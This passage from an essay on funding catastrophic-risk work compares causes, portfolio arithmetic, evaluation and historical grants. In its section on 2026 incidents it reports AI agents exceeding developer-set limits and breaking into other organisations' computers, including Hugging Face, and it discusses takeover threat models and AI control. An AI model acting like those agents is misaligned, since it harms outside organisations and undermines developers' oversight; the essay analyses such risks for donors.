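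Across the wider network of organisations that try to direct donations to effective charities, about half the money goes to global health, according to a rough estimate in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026). Around 30% goes to reducing catastrophic risks, up from 20% in 2024, and around 10% to helping animals. The hypothetical donor could fund any one of these causes without leaving the others unfunded.

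In October 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any shares it receives from investing in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, as soon as it gets them. The purpose is to keep its work on AI policy independent, as the foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains, rather than to diversify its giving. Companies do some of the most important safety work, so Coefficient Giving wants to invest in them without keeping a stake in their profits. The shares won't produce cash for some time, nobody knows what they will be worth, and Coefficient Giving may choose other recipients later. The commitment is therefore poor evidence about how it ranks malaria nets against AI research. It also makes the foundation's future income depend partly on how well AI companies do.

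### Rethink Priorities' tools for comparing causes

Rethink Priorities has built online tools that make such comparisons more explicit. In its cross-cause model, users enter a project's cost, how likely it is to have any effect, how likely that effect is to be harmful, and how large the effect would be. For work on animals, they also choose how much an animal's suffering counts. The program then repeatedly draws random values from the ranges they entered and shows the average result and how widely the results vary.

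Another tool, the Moral Parliament, is for people who are unsure which moral view is right. They give each view delegates in proportion to their credence in it, score each project by each view's standards, and choose a rule for turning the scores into a budget. The table shows a simplified version for the invented donor, using invented numbers and scores from 0 to 10.

| Delegates' view | Delegates | Nets | AI research | Detection |
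|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people alive today, and avoid achieving nothing | 45 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Count all future generations, and maximise expected value | 35 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Help people alive today, and avoid the worst disasters | 20 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

The result depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Where the $10 million goes |
|---|---|
| Follow the view with the most delegates | All to nets |
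| Multiply each score by the number of delegates and add up | All to detection |
| Hold a vote, drop the option with fewest votes and vote again | All to AI research |
| Let each group spend its own share | $4.5 million to nets, $3.5 million to AI research, $2 million to detection |

Suppose the first 45 delegates no longer mind a high chance of achieving nothing, but still count only people alive today. On the AI experts' figures, AI research saves somewhat more lives in expectation than nets, so these delegates would give research 10 and nets about 8. Research would then win under each of the first three rules. On the superforecasters' figures, they would give research only about 1.6, and none of the four results would change. A donor's attitude to risk therefore matters much more if the AI experts are right than if the superforecasters are.

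Some rankings depend less on attitude to risk. When Rethink Priorities compared causes in 2023, campaigns to help caged hens ranked above bed nets under almost every attitude to risk that it tested, given its estimates of how much hens can suffer.

The 0-to-10 scale also affects the answer. If the 35 delegates who count all future generations could score AI research thousands of times as high as nets, they would decide the total whatever the other 65 thought. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can put different moral views on a common scale. A program can show the donor which choices the result depends on, but it can't settle that question.

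Rethink Priorities has also started a Cross-Cause Fund, which *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* describes as the first of its kind. It pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. A donor who gives to it is relying on others to compare the causes as well as choose the grants.

### Hits-based giving and the arithmetic of small portfolios

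Some funders accept that most of their grants will fail, as long as a few succeed on an enormous scale. Coefficient Giving calls this hits-based giving. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring*, introduce it with the Green Revolution, which averted mass famine, and the contraceptive pill. They write that both came when they did because two donors were willing to take risks. These examples show that philanthropy can have huge successes, but not how often, because people forget the grants that led nowhere.

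In venture capital, very roughly 4% of investments return more than ten times the amount invested. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for work on existential risks. If each grant has a 4% chance of a large success and the grants are independent, the chance that n grants produce no large successes is 0.96ⁿ.

| Number of grants | Chance of no large success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 5 | 82% |
| 17 | 50% |
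| 57 | 10% |
| 100 | 2% |

A donor who made five grants of $2 million would therefore have an 82% chance of seeing no large success. This needn't worry someone who maximises expected value, but it makes the results hard to interpret, because five failures are almost as likely if the donor chose well as if none of the projects could have worked.

Splitting money into smaller grants helps only if they are about as likely to succeed as larger ones. If a $2 million grant has a 4% chance of a large success and a $200,000 grant has a tenth of that chance, fifty small grants have about an 18% chance of producing at least one large success, the same as five big ones. The donor could instead give to a fund that makes many full-sized grants. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 grants for technical AI safety in 2025, and about eight of those would be large successes if the 4% rate applied.

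Assuming that the grants succeed or fail independently is a bigger problem. Suppose they all rely on the same threat model, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has an 8% chance of a large success, and if it is wrong, none can succeed. Each grant's overall chance is still 4%, but the chance that all 57 fail is now about 50%, compared with 10% if they were independent. Adding more grants based on the same model can't bring it below 50%. To do better, the donor needs some grants that would be useful under other threat models.

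### Grants that work under several threat models

Individual projects can also protect against more than one danger. The table lists four examples.

| Measure | Threat models it covers | Threat models it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unknown pathogens | Natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks | Nuclear war, AI takeover without disease, pathogens the detectors can't read |
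| Respirators and other protective equipment | Any disease that people catch by breathing | Diseases spread by food, water or insects, and dangers other than disease |
| Food that needs little sunlight | Nuclear winter, huge volcanic eruptions, asteroid strikes | Pandemics, AI takeover |
| Resilience to AI | Criminal misuse, accidents, attacks by AI systems of moderate ability | A sudden takeover by far more capable systems |

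Laboratories can find an unknown pathogen by reading all the genetic material in sewage or other samples and looking for any sequence that is quickly becoming more common. If infections double every five days, noticing the disease when one person in 10,000 has it, rather than one in 100, gives about 33 extra days to respond.

This method could still miss something important. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals Biosecurity* mentions mirror bacteria as one of the new biological threats that may be among the biggest risks to humanity. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. The enzymes that laboratories normally use to copy DNA don't work on its mirror image, so standard equipment would probably not detect mirror bacteria.

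Governments have also begun paying for detection. The British government is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab that will work on early detection, vaccines and treatments, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, mostly in computing, access to models and technical support. Clara would want to know what the donor's money would add to this.

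How much respirators achieve depends on how easily the disease spreads. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and protective measures prevent 80% of infections. Each person then infects 0.6 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If each would normally infect twelve, they would still infect 2.4 on average with the same measures, and the outbreak would keep growing. Even then, respirators could help keep the people who run power stations and deliver food alive. They would do much less against mirror bacteria that survived in soil and infected people through cuts.

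Researchers who study food after a loss of sunlight have suggested growing seaweed, moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator, turning wood into sugar, and feeding natural gas to bacteria that produce protein. These methods would be useful whether smoke from burning cities, volcanic gas or asteroid dust had dimmed the sun. A donor needn't settle the dispute about nuclear smoke, because volcanoes are a danger either way. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 ruined harvests in Europe and North America the following year, and eruptions of that size seem to happen once or twice in a thousand years. Asteroids add little to the case, because astronomers have found most of the large ones. Factory-made sugar and protein would be hard to produce if a war had destroyed the electricity supply, and no food project can make countries with a surplus share it.

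For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed in 2025 that governments make society more resilient instead of trying to keep powerful systems in a few hands. Their proposals include helping defenders find and fix software weaknesses, learning from incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening institutions such as the free press. Many of these measures protect against harm from both people and AI systems. Coefficient Giving recounts that OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in 2026. Better security would help such a company whether a criminal or an AI system chose the target.

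Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, which would give people time to strengthen their defences. Someone who expects AI systems to become far more capable than people within a few years will doubt there is enough time. Resilience also does little about the aims AI systems acquire in training. Anna would therefore value resilience less than Boris.

### Breadth against depth

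A grant that covers a single threat model well can be better than one that covers many. Suppose resilience work removes a small share of the danger from AI, whatever its cause, while research on AI control removes four times that share of the danger from loss of control and none of the rest. The research is better if loss of control makes up more than a quarter of the total danger. Anna, who puts it at 80%, should therefore choose the research, and Boris, who puts it at 20%, should choose resilience. They don't have to agree on the exact share to know which grant each should prefer.

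Broad measures may also be weakest in the cases that matter most. A disease that could kill everyone would have to get past detectors, respirators and remote islands, so equipment that stops most outbreaks may do very little against it. An opponent that can plan may also get around such measures. For example, an AI system that meant to kill people with an engineered disease might switch to another method if it found them well protected. Respirators would then reduce the risk from AI by less than the number of imagined disease scenarios suggests.

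How much this matters depends on whose lives the donor counts. The superforecasters put the chance of an engineered disease killing more than a tenth of humanity at 0.8%, which implies at least 6.5 million expected deaths among people alive today from disasters short of extinction. They put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, which implies about 820,000 more. A donor who counts only people alive today has good reason to fund equipment that works in the milder disasters. If the donor also counts 10¹⁴ future lives, the expected loss from extinction is ten billion lives, and the milder disasters matter mainly if they make extinction or lasting collapse more likely.

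The two donors might buy different things even if both chose protective equipment. The first would get the most from cheap respirators for millions of people. The second might spend the same money on a few thousand people, giving them buildings with filtered air and enough food and other supplies to stay isolated for years. That would barely change the number of deaths in most pandemics, but it could leave survivors after the worst one.

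## Learning whether a grant worked when the disaster has not happened

Donors will want to know later whether their grant worked. If they pay for pathogen detectors, ten years without a catastrophic pandemic would be very weak evidence that it did.

Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 0.1%, and a grant cuts that risk by a tenth. The probability of a year without the disaster is then 99.91% with the grant and 99.90% without it, so one such year favours the view that the grant worked by a ratio of only about 1.0001 to 1. It would take nearly 7,000 such years to favour that view by 2 to 1. The donor assumed that the $10 million AI grant would remove only 0.001% of the risk, and for an effect that small it would take about 69 million years.

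A disaster wouldn't show that the grant had failed, either. A grant that cuts the risk by a tenth leaves nine-tenths of it in place, so a disaster could still happen even if the grant did everything its donor hoped.

### What a donor can observe sooner

A donor can check whether the early steps in a grant's plan have worked. Suppose the AI grant pays researchers to develop a test for whether AI systems deceive their users. The donor estimates an 80% chance that the researchers will finish it, a 30% chance that a leading company will then adopt it, and a 10% chance that an adopted test will one day stop a dangerous system that other tests would have missed. The grant's chance of success is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.1, or 2.4%. That chance rises only to 3% if the researchers finish the test, but to 10% if a company then adopts it.

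A donor learns little from outputs such as finished tests, published reports and trained researchers, because most of the doubt is about what effects these outputs will have. Grantees can also increase outputs more easily than anything else when a funder asks for results.

A company's adoption of the test is better evidence, but the company may have adopted it because its systems already passed. It might also have developed a similar test without the grant. Passing the test may also reassure engineers and lead them to take more risks. The donor could ask whether the company has ever delayed or changed a system because of the test.

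Counting near misses, such as false alarms and small outbreaks, can mislead. Suppose dangerous laboratory accidents fall from 100 a year to 60, while better monitoring raises the share reported from 20% to 50%. The number of reports rises from 20 to 30, so a programme that cut accidents by 40% looks like a failure.

The donor can also write down forecasts before paying, for example a 60% chance that two companies will use the test within three years. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about the donor's judgement. But if the donor makes thirty unrelated forecasts at 60% and only nine come true, the donor should trust their own judgement less, because bad luck alone would produce a result that poor only about one time in a thousand. Skill at such forecasts may still not carry over to forecasting extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-run questions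 was almost unrelated to long-run estimates.

### What it is worth to find out first

Instead of judging a grant afterwards, the donor could pay for research before choosing one. The payoff table used to compare rules for choosing shows how much this might be worth. With credences of 0.1 in the AI threat model, 0.1 in the pathogen model and 0.8 in neither, the best grant is detection, which saves 2,300 lives in expectation. A donor who knew the right column in advance would fund AI research in the first case (20,000 lives), detection in the second (12,000) and nets in the third (2,000). In thousands of lives, the expected value is

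0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.8.

If the good a grant does is proportional to its size, the donor could spend up to about 52% of the $10 million budget on finding out. At that limit, the remaining 48% would do as much good as the full budget would have done without the knowledge.

No real study would give certainty. Suppose a study of AI systems has a 60% chance of producing a worrying result if the AI threat model is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. After a worrying result, the donor's credence in that threat model rises from 10% to 18%, and AI research becomes the best choice. After any other result, the donor stays with detection. The expected value with the study is 2.6, so it is worth at most about 12% of the budget.

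The table repeats the calculation for the other two sets of credences.

| Credences | Best grant now | With certain knowledge | Most to pay for certainty | Most to pay for the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 52% | 12% |
| 0.3, 0.05, 0.65 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 27% | Nothing |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.96 | 2 | 2.56 | 22% | Nothing |

The study is worthless to the second and third donors because, whatever the result, the second would fund AI research and the third would buy nets. So before paying for research, a donor should ask which grant they would make after each possible result.

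Real research also takes time, during which children die of malaria and AI systems become more powerful. Experts may disagree about what the results mean, and even answering one of the best questions from FRI's 2023 project would have closed only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. But many donors can use the same results. A funder with $1 billion and the first donor's views could justify paying up to about $115 million for the study, though diminishing returns would lower this figure.

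Bates argues that funders should spend significantly more on learning whether the risk from AI is high or low. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. They estimated the probability of each of six steps leading to a catastrophe, and multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 worlds, each time picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. The risk was below 3% in about half of these worlds and at least 50% in about one in twenty. The geometric mean of the simulated risks was 1.6%.

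Low risks are so common in the simulation because one low answer sharply reduces the estimated risk, and later high answers can't raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged.

Bates concludes that funders should prepare separate plans for a dangerous world and a fairly safe one, instead of a single plan for a moderate risk. In the dangerous world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AI to stay in control of it. In the safer one, they could skip precautions that he thinks might cost trillions of dollars. He suggests studying whether people could contain an AI system that was trying to take power. He thinks that if their chance of containing it were about 60% or better, the world would very likely be one of the safer ones.

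The simulation leaves the average risk near the original 18.7%, and a donor who maximises expected value and has to choose now should still use that average. The wide spread is a reason to look for more evidence, as Bates says, but it comes from disagreement among 42 people who chose to answer a survey. Bates also admits that his method doesn't work properly if the steps are related. For example, if AI systems are easy to align, they may also be easy to contain.

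### What the incidents of 2026 add

Sometimes real incidents provide evidence without anyone paying for a study. In 2026, AI agents from more than one leading company acted outside the limits their developers had set, and some broke into other organisations' computers. The attack on Hugging Face was one of these incidents.

People worried about loss of control had long predicted such behaviour. They argued that an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to seek more information and access than its developers intended. Many sceptics wanted to see this behaviour in practice before giving the argument much weight, and others expected developers to correct it in time.

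The incidents should narrow the dispute about whether capable agents will stay within their limits, since it is now hard to argue that they will do so just because developers have told them to. The incidents do less to settle whether AI systems will have lasting aims of their own, because an agent may break into a computer only because that is the quickest way to finish a task. The evidence is mixed on whether developers will correct bad behaviour in time. The developers found out and responded, but only after agents had entered outsiders' systems.

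An agent that breaks into a company's computers has met at most part of the test that FRI's 2023 sceptics gave a 1% chance of being met, because the agent would also have to copy itself and avoid shutdown. Bates's survey also separates an earlier step from a later one. His respondents already thought it about 85% likely, on average, that a misaligned system would get the chance to do a lot of damage, and the self-described experts agreed. The experts thought it more likely than the whole group did that the system could go on to disempower humanity, at 76% compared with 57%. The incidents are mainly evidence about the earlier step.

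Suppose a donor thinks such incidents were twice as likely if the AI threat model is right as if it is wrong. The incidents are then as informative as a worrying result from the imagined study. The donor who began with a credence of 10% should switch from detection to AI research. The donor who began with 2% should move to about 4% and still buy nets. Two experts with credences of 10% and 1% would move to about 18% and 2%, still about a factor of nine apart. The 2-to-1 ratio is invented, and sceptics who always expected careless security at AI companies would choose a lower one.

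The incidents also don't show that earlier AI safety grants failed. Without the research those grants paid for, there might have been more incidents, or people might have taken longer to understand them. To tell whether the grants helped, a donor would need to compare companies that used the research with similar companies that didn't, and there are too few leading companies to do this well.

### Carnegie and the Soviet weapons

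In 1983 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, began funding work on avoiding nuclear war. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up with around 30,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, led a Carnegie-funded study of how control of those weapons might fail. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had already proposed giving the Soviets humanitarian aid and helping them secure their weapons, but withdrew the plan after strong opposition in Congress.

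Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, used participants' accounts and foundation records to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 November 1991 Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought together Carter, Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar, and staff began drafting a new bill that day. Two days later Carter briefed 16 senators over breakfast. Within about a week the Senate voted 86 to 8 for $500 million to help secure and destroy the weapons. In remarks published by the Department of Defense, Carter later recalled that a colleague had flown his analysis to Washington the night before the breakfast.

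At the time, the threat model was unusually easy to check. The weapons existed, the state guarding them was collapsing, and Soviet officials were in Washington asking for help. But nobody at Carnegie could have foreseen this in 1983, when the foundation was worried about war between the superpowers. The foundation paid for years of research and meetings before an opportunity arose to use them.

Much of the programme's later work is on record. By the end of 2009 it had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles, according to figures Soskis collected. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) describes a 1994 operation that removed 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, enough for 20 to 30 weapons. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, an early critique, criticised the programme for doing relatively little and for spending money on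 things like housing for former Soviet officers. Nunn admitted that it had started slowly, but thought it had led Russian officials to give more attention to their own weapons even before most of the money arrived.

It is much harder to say how much of this would have happened without the foundations. Nunn said Carter's report had "an astounding effect". NTI's *Nunn-Lugar Award for Promoting Nuclear Security* calls Carnegie's role "indispensable", though Nunn co-founded NTI, so this isn't an independent opinion. But Nunn had worried about the security of nuclear weapons since 1975, when a guard at an American base in Germany secretly warned him about conditions there. His staff and Lugar's were working on a similar plan before they met Carter. Soskis thinks Nunn might have got a similar bill through Congress without the report, but almost certainly not as quickly.

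The earlier bill is an imperfect comparison for judging the effect of Carter's briefing. Congress rejected help before the briefing and approved it afterwards, but in the meantime Lugar had joined and brought Republican support, and the new bill left out much of the humanitarian aid. Participants' accounts also differ on when the first bill was withdrawn. Some put it six days before the meeting with Carter, while Nunn remembered late September, which would have left more time for other influences.

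Suppose the report brought the programme forward by a year, and that in this year the programme halved a 1% chance of someone stealing a bomb and killing 100,000 people with it. The report would then have saved 500 lives in expectation. If the chance was 10%, it would have saved 5,000, and no record shows which figure is closer. The cost is also uncertain, because Soskis had not established how much the foundations spent on the field in total. One stolen bomb would not have ended humanity, so even a great success here is weak evidence of how much the work reduced existential risk.

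### MacArthur's exit from the nuclear field

The MacArthur Foundation had helped to fund the research behind the Nunn-Lugar programme. In 2015 it adopted a more ambitious plan, called a Big Bet. It wanted countries to stop making material for nuclear weapons and to eliminate their stocks of it, and it hoped for an international agreement on this by 2030. By 2025, it hoped for a more stable system of nuclear treaties and norms. Between October 2014 and June 2020 it made 228 grants totalling $100.8 million.

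At first, this plan seemed reasonable. Many countries had reduced or given up their stocks of such material between 2010 and 2016. Then Donald Trump became president, and the United States withdrew from several agreements. MacArthur put more money into protecting existing treaties but kept its original goals.

ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020), the evaluation that MacArthur commissioned, found that grantees had produced many credible policy proposals, kept officials from rival countries talking, and contributed to some national decisions, such as the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina. The evaluators described much of the progress on treaties as palliative, meaning it slowed a decline without reversing it. The treaty system was considerably weaker than in 2015, and they saw no clear path from the grants to MacArthur's goals.

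The number of nuclear weapons in the world had not risen much. The evaluators at ORS Impact took this as one sign of stability but could not link it to the grants. The number might have stayed steady even if MacArthur had spent nothing, and the treaties might have weakened further without the grants. The evaluators acknowledged that the evidence of progress could be weak because the times were bad, the plan had gaps, or the data weren't good enough to show the grants' effects.

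The MacArthur Foundation decided at the end of 2020 to leave the nuclear field, after planning a final $30 million in grants, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. Its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* says the foundation could not see how to reach its goals in time. The evaluation was one of several things the board considered. The foundation also warns against using the findings to judge its grantees' work in general or the wider nuclear field, because the evaluators assessed neither.

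So the evaluation supports giving up a particular plan with a deadline, but it is much weaker evidence about whether nuclear grants are worthwhile. An evaluator who visited Carnegie's grantees in 1988 would probably also have found good reports, useful meetings and no clear path to a safer world. If an opportunity like the one in 1991 has a 5% chance of arising each year, even a well-run programme has a 74% chance of seeing none in six years. But this argument could excuse almost any failure, so a funder who relies on it should say in advance what would persuade them to stop.

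Some effects of MacArthur's exit were easier to observe. Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reports that, according to grantees, the nuclear field faced the most acute difficulties of the areas MacArthur was leaving. If another opportunity like 1991 arises, fewer experts may be ready for it, and nobody will be able to show what the missing experts would have achieved.

### The grant to OpenAI

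In March 2017, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a young nonprofit laboratory. As part of the partnership, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership, particularly from the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It also disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky and people at OpenAI.

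Critics questioned the reasoning behind Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI straight away. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must be getting something else from the deal, which he thought was an endorsement from a funder known for its concern about AI safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

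OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and become one of the most powerful companies in the field, but this doesn't show whether the grant did good or harm. Karnofsky may have made OpenAI more careful at an important time. The endorsement may also have helped it recruit people who cared about safety, and their work may have helped it build powerful systems sooner. In 2023, after Karnofsky had left, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. This suggests that board seats gave less control than a donor in 2017 might have hoped, although it doesn't show that Karnofsky's seat achieved nothing.

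OpenAI already existed in 2017 and had wealthy backers, so the grant shouldn't be credited or blamed for everything the company has done since. To judge the grant's effect, we would have to compare OpenAI with a version of the company that nobody can observe, one with somewhat less money, no endorsement from Open Philanthropy and someone else on its board. Minutes and interviews might show whether Karnofsky changed particular decisions, but people would still disagree about whether OpenAI's faster growth made the world safer or more dangerous.

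This makes the OpenAI grant harder to judge than the other two cases. Few people think that locking up loose uranium made a disaster more likely, so they mostly disagree about how much good Carnegie's funding did. With OpenAI, people disagree about whether the grant raised or lowered the risk. The opportunity cost is clearer, since at $5,000 per life the same $30 million would have prevented about 6,000 deaths from malaria.

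### The cases that nobody remembers

These three cases are not a fair sample of grants to prevent disasters. People write about Nunn-Lugar because Congress passed a famous law, and about the OpenAI grant because OpenAI became famous. MacArthur's programme is easier to study than most because the foundation paid for an evaluation and published it.

Suppose a funder makes 100 grants, of which 4 are great successes, 6 do harm and 90 have no detectable effect. If historians write about all of the successes, half of the harmful grants and one in thirty of the rest, they will describe ten grants, four of them successes. A reader who knows only these accounts will think the success rate is 40% when it is 4%.

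Looking only at famous grants leaves out programmes such as the Hewlett Foundation's, which made grants from 2008 to 2014 to reduce the risk of a nuclear disaster but is much less famous than Carnegie's (ORS Impact, *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative*, 2015). A funder could get a fairer picture by picking a past year and following up every grant it made on existential risks that year, including those to organisations that have since closed. Its staff would still have to guess what would have happened without each grant.
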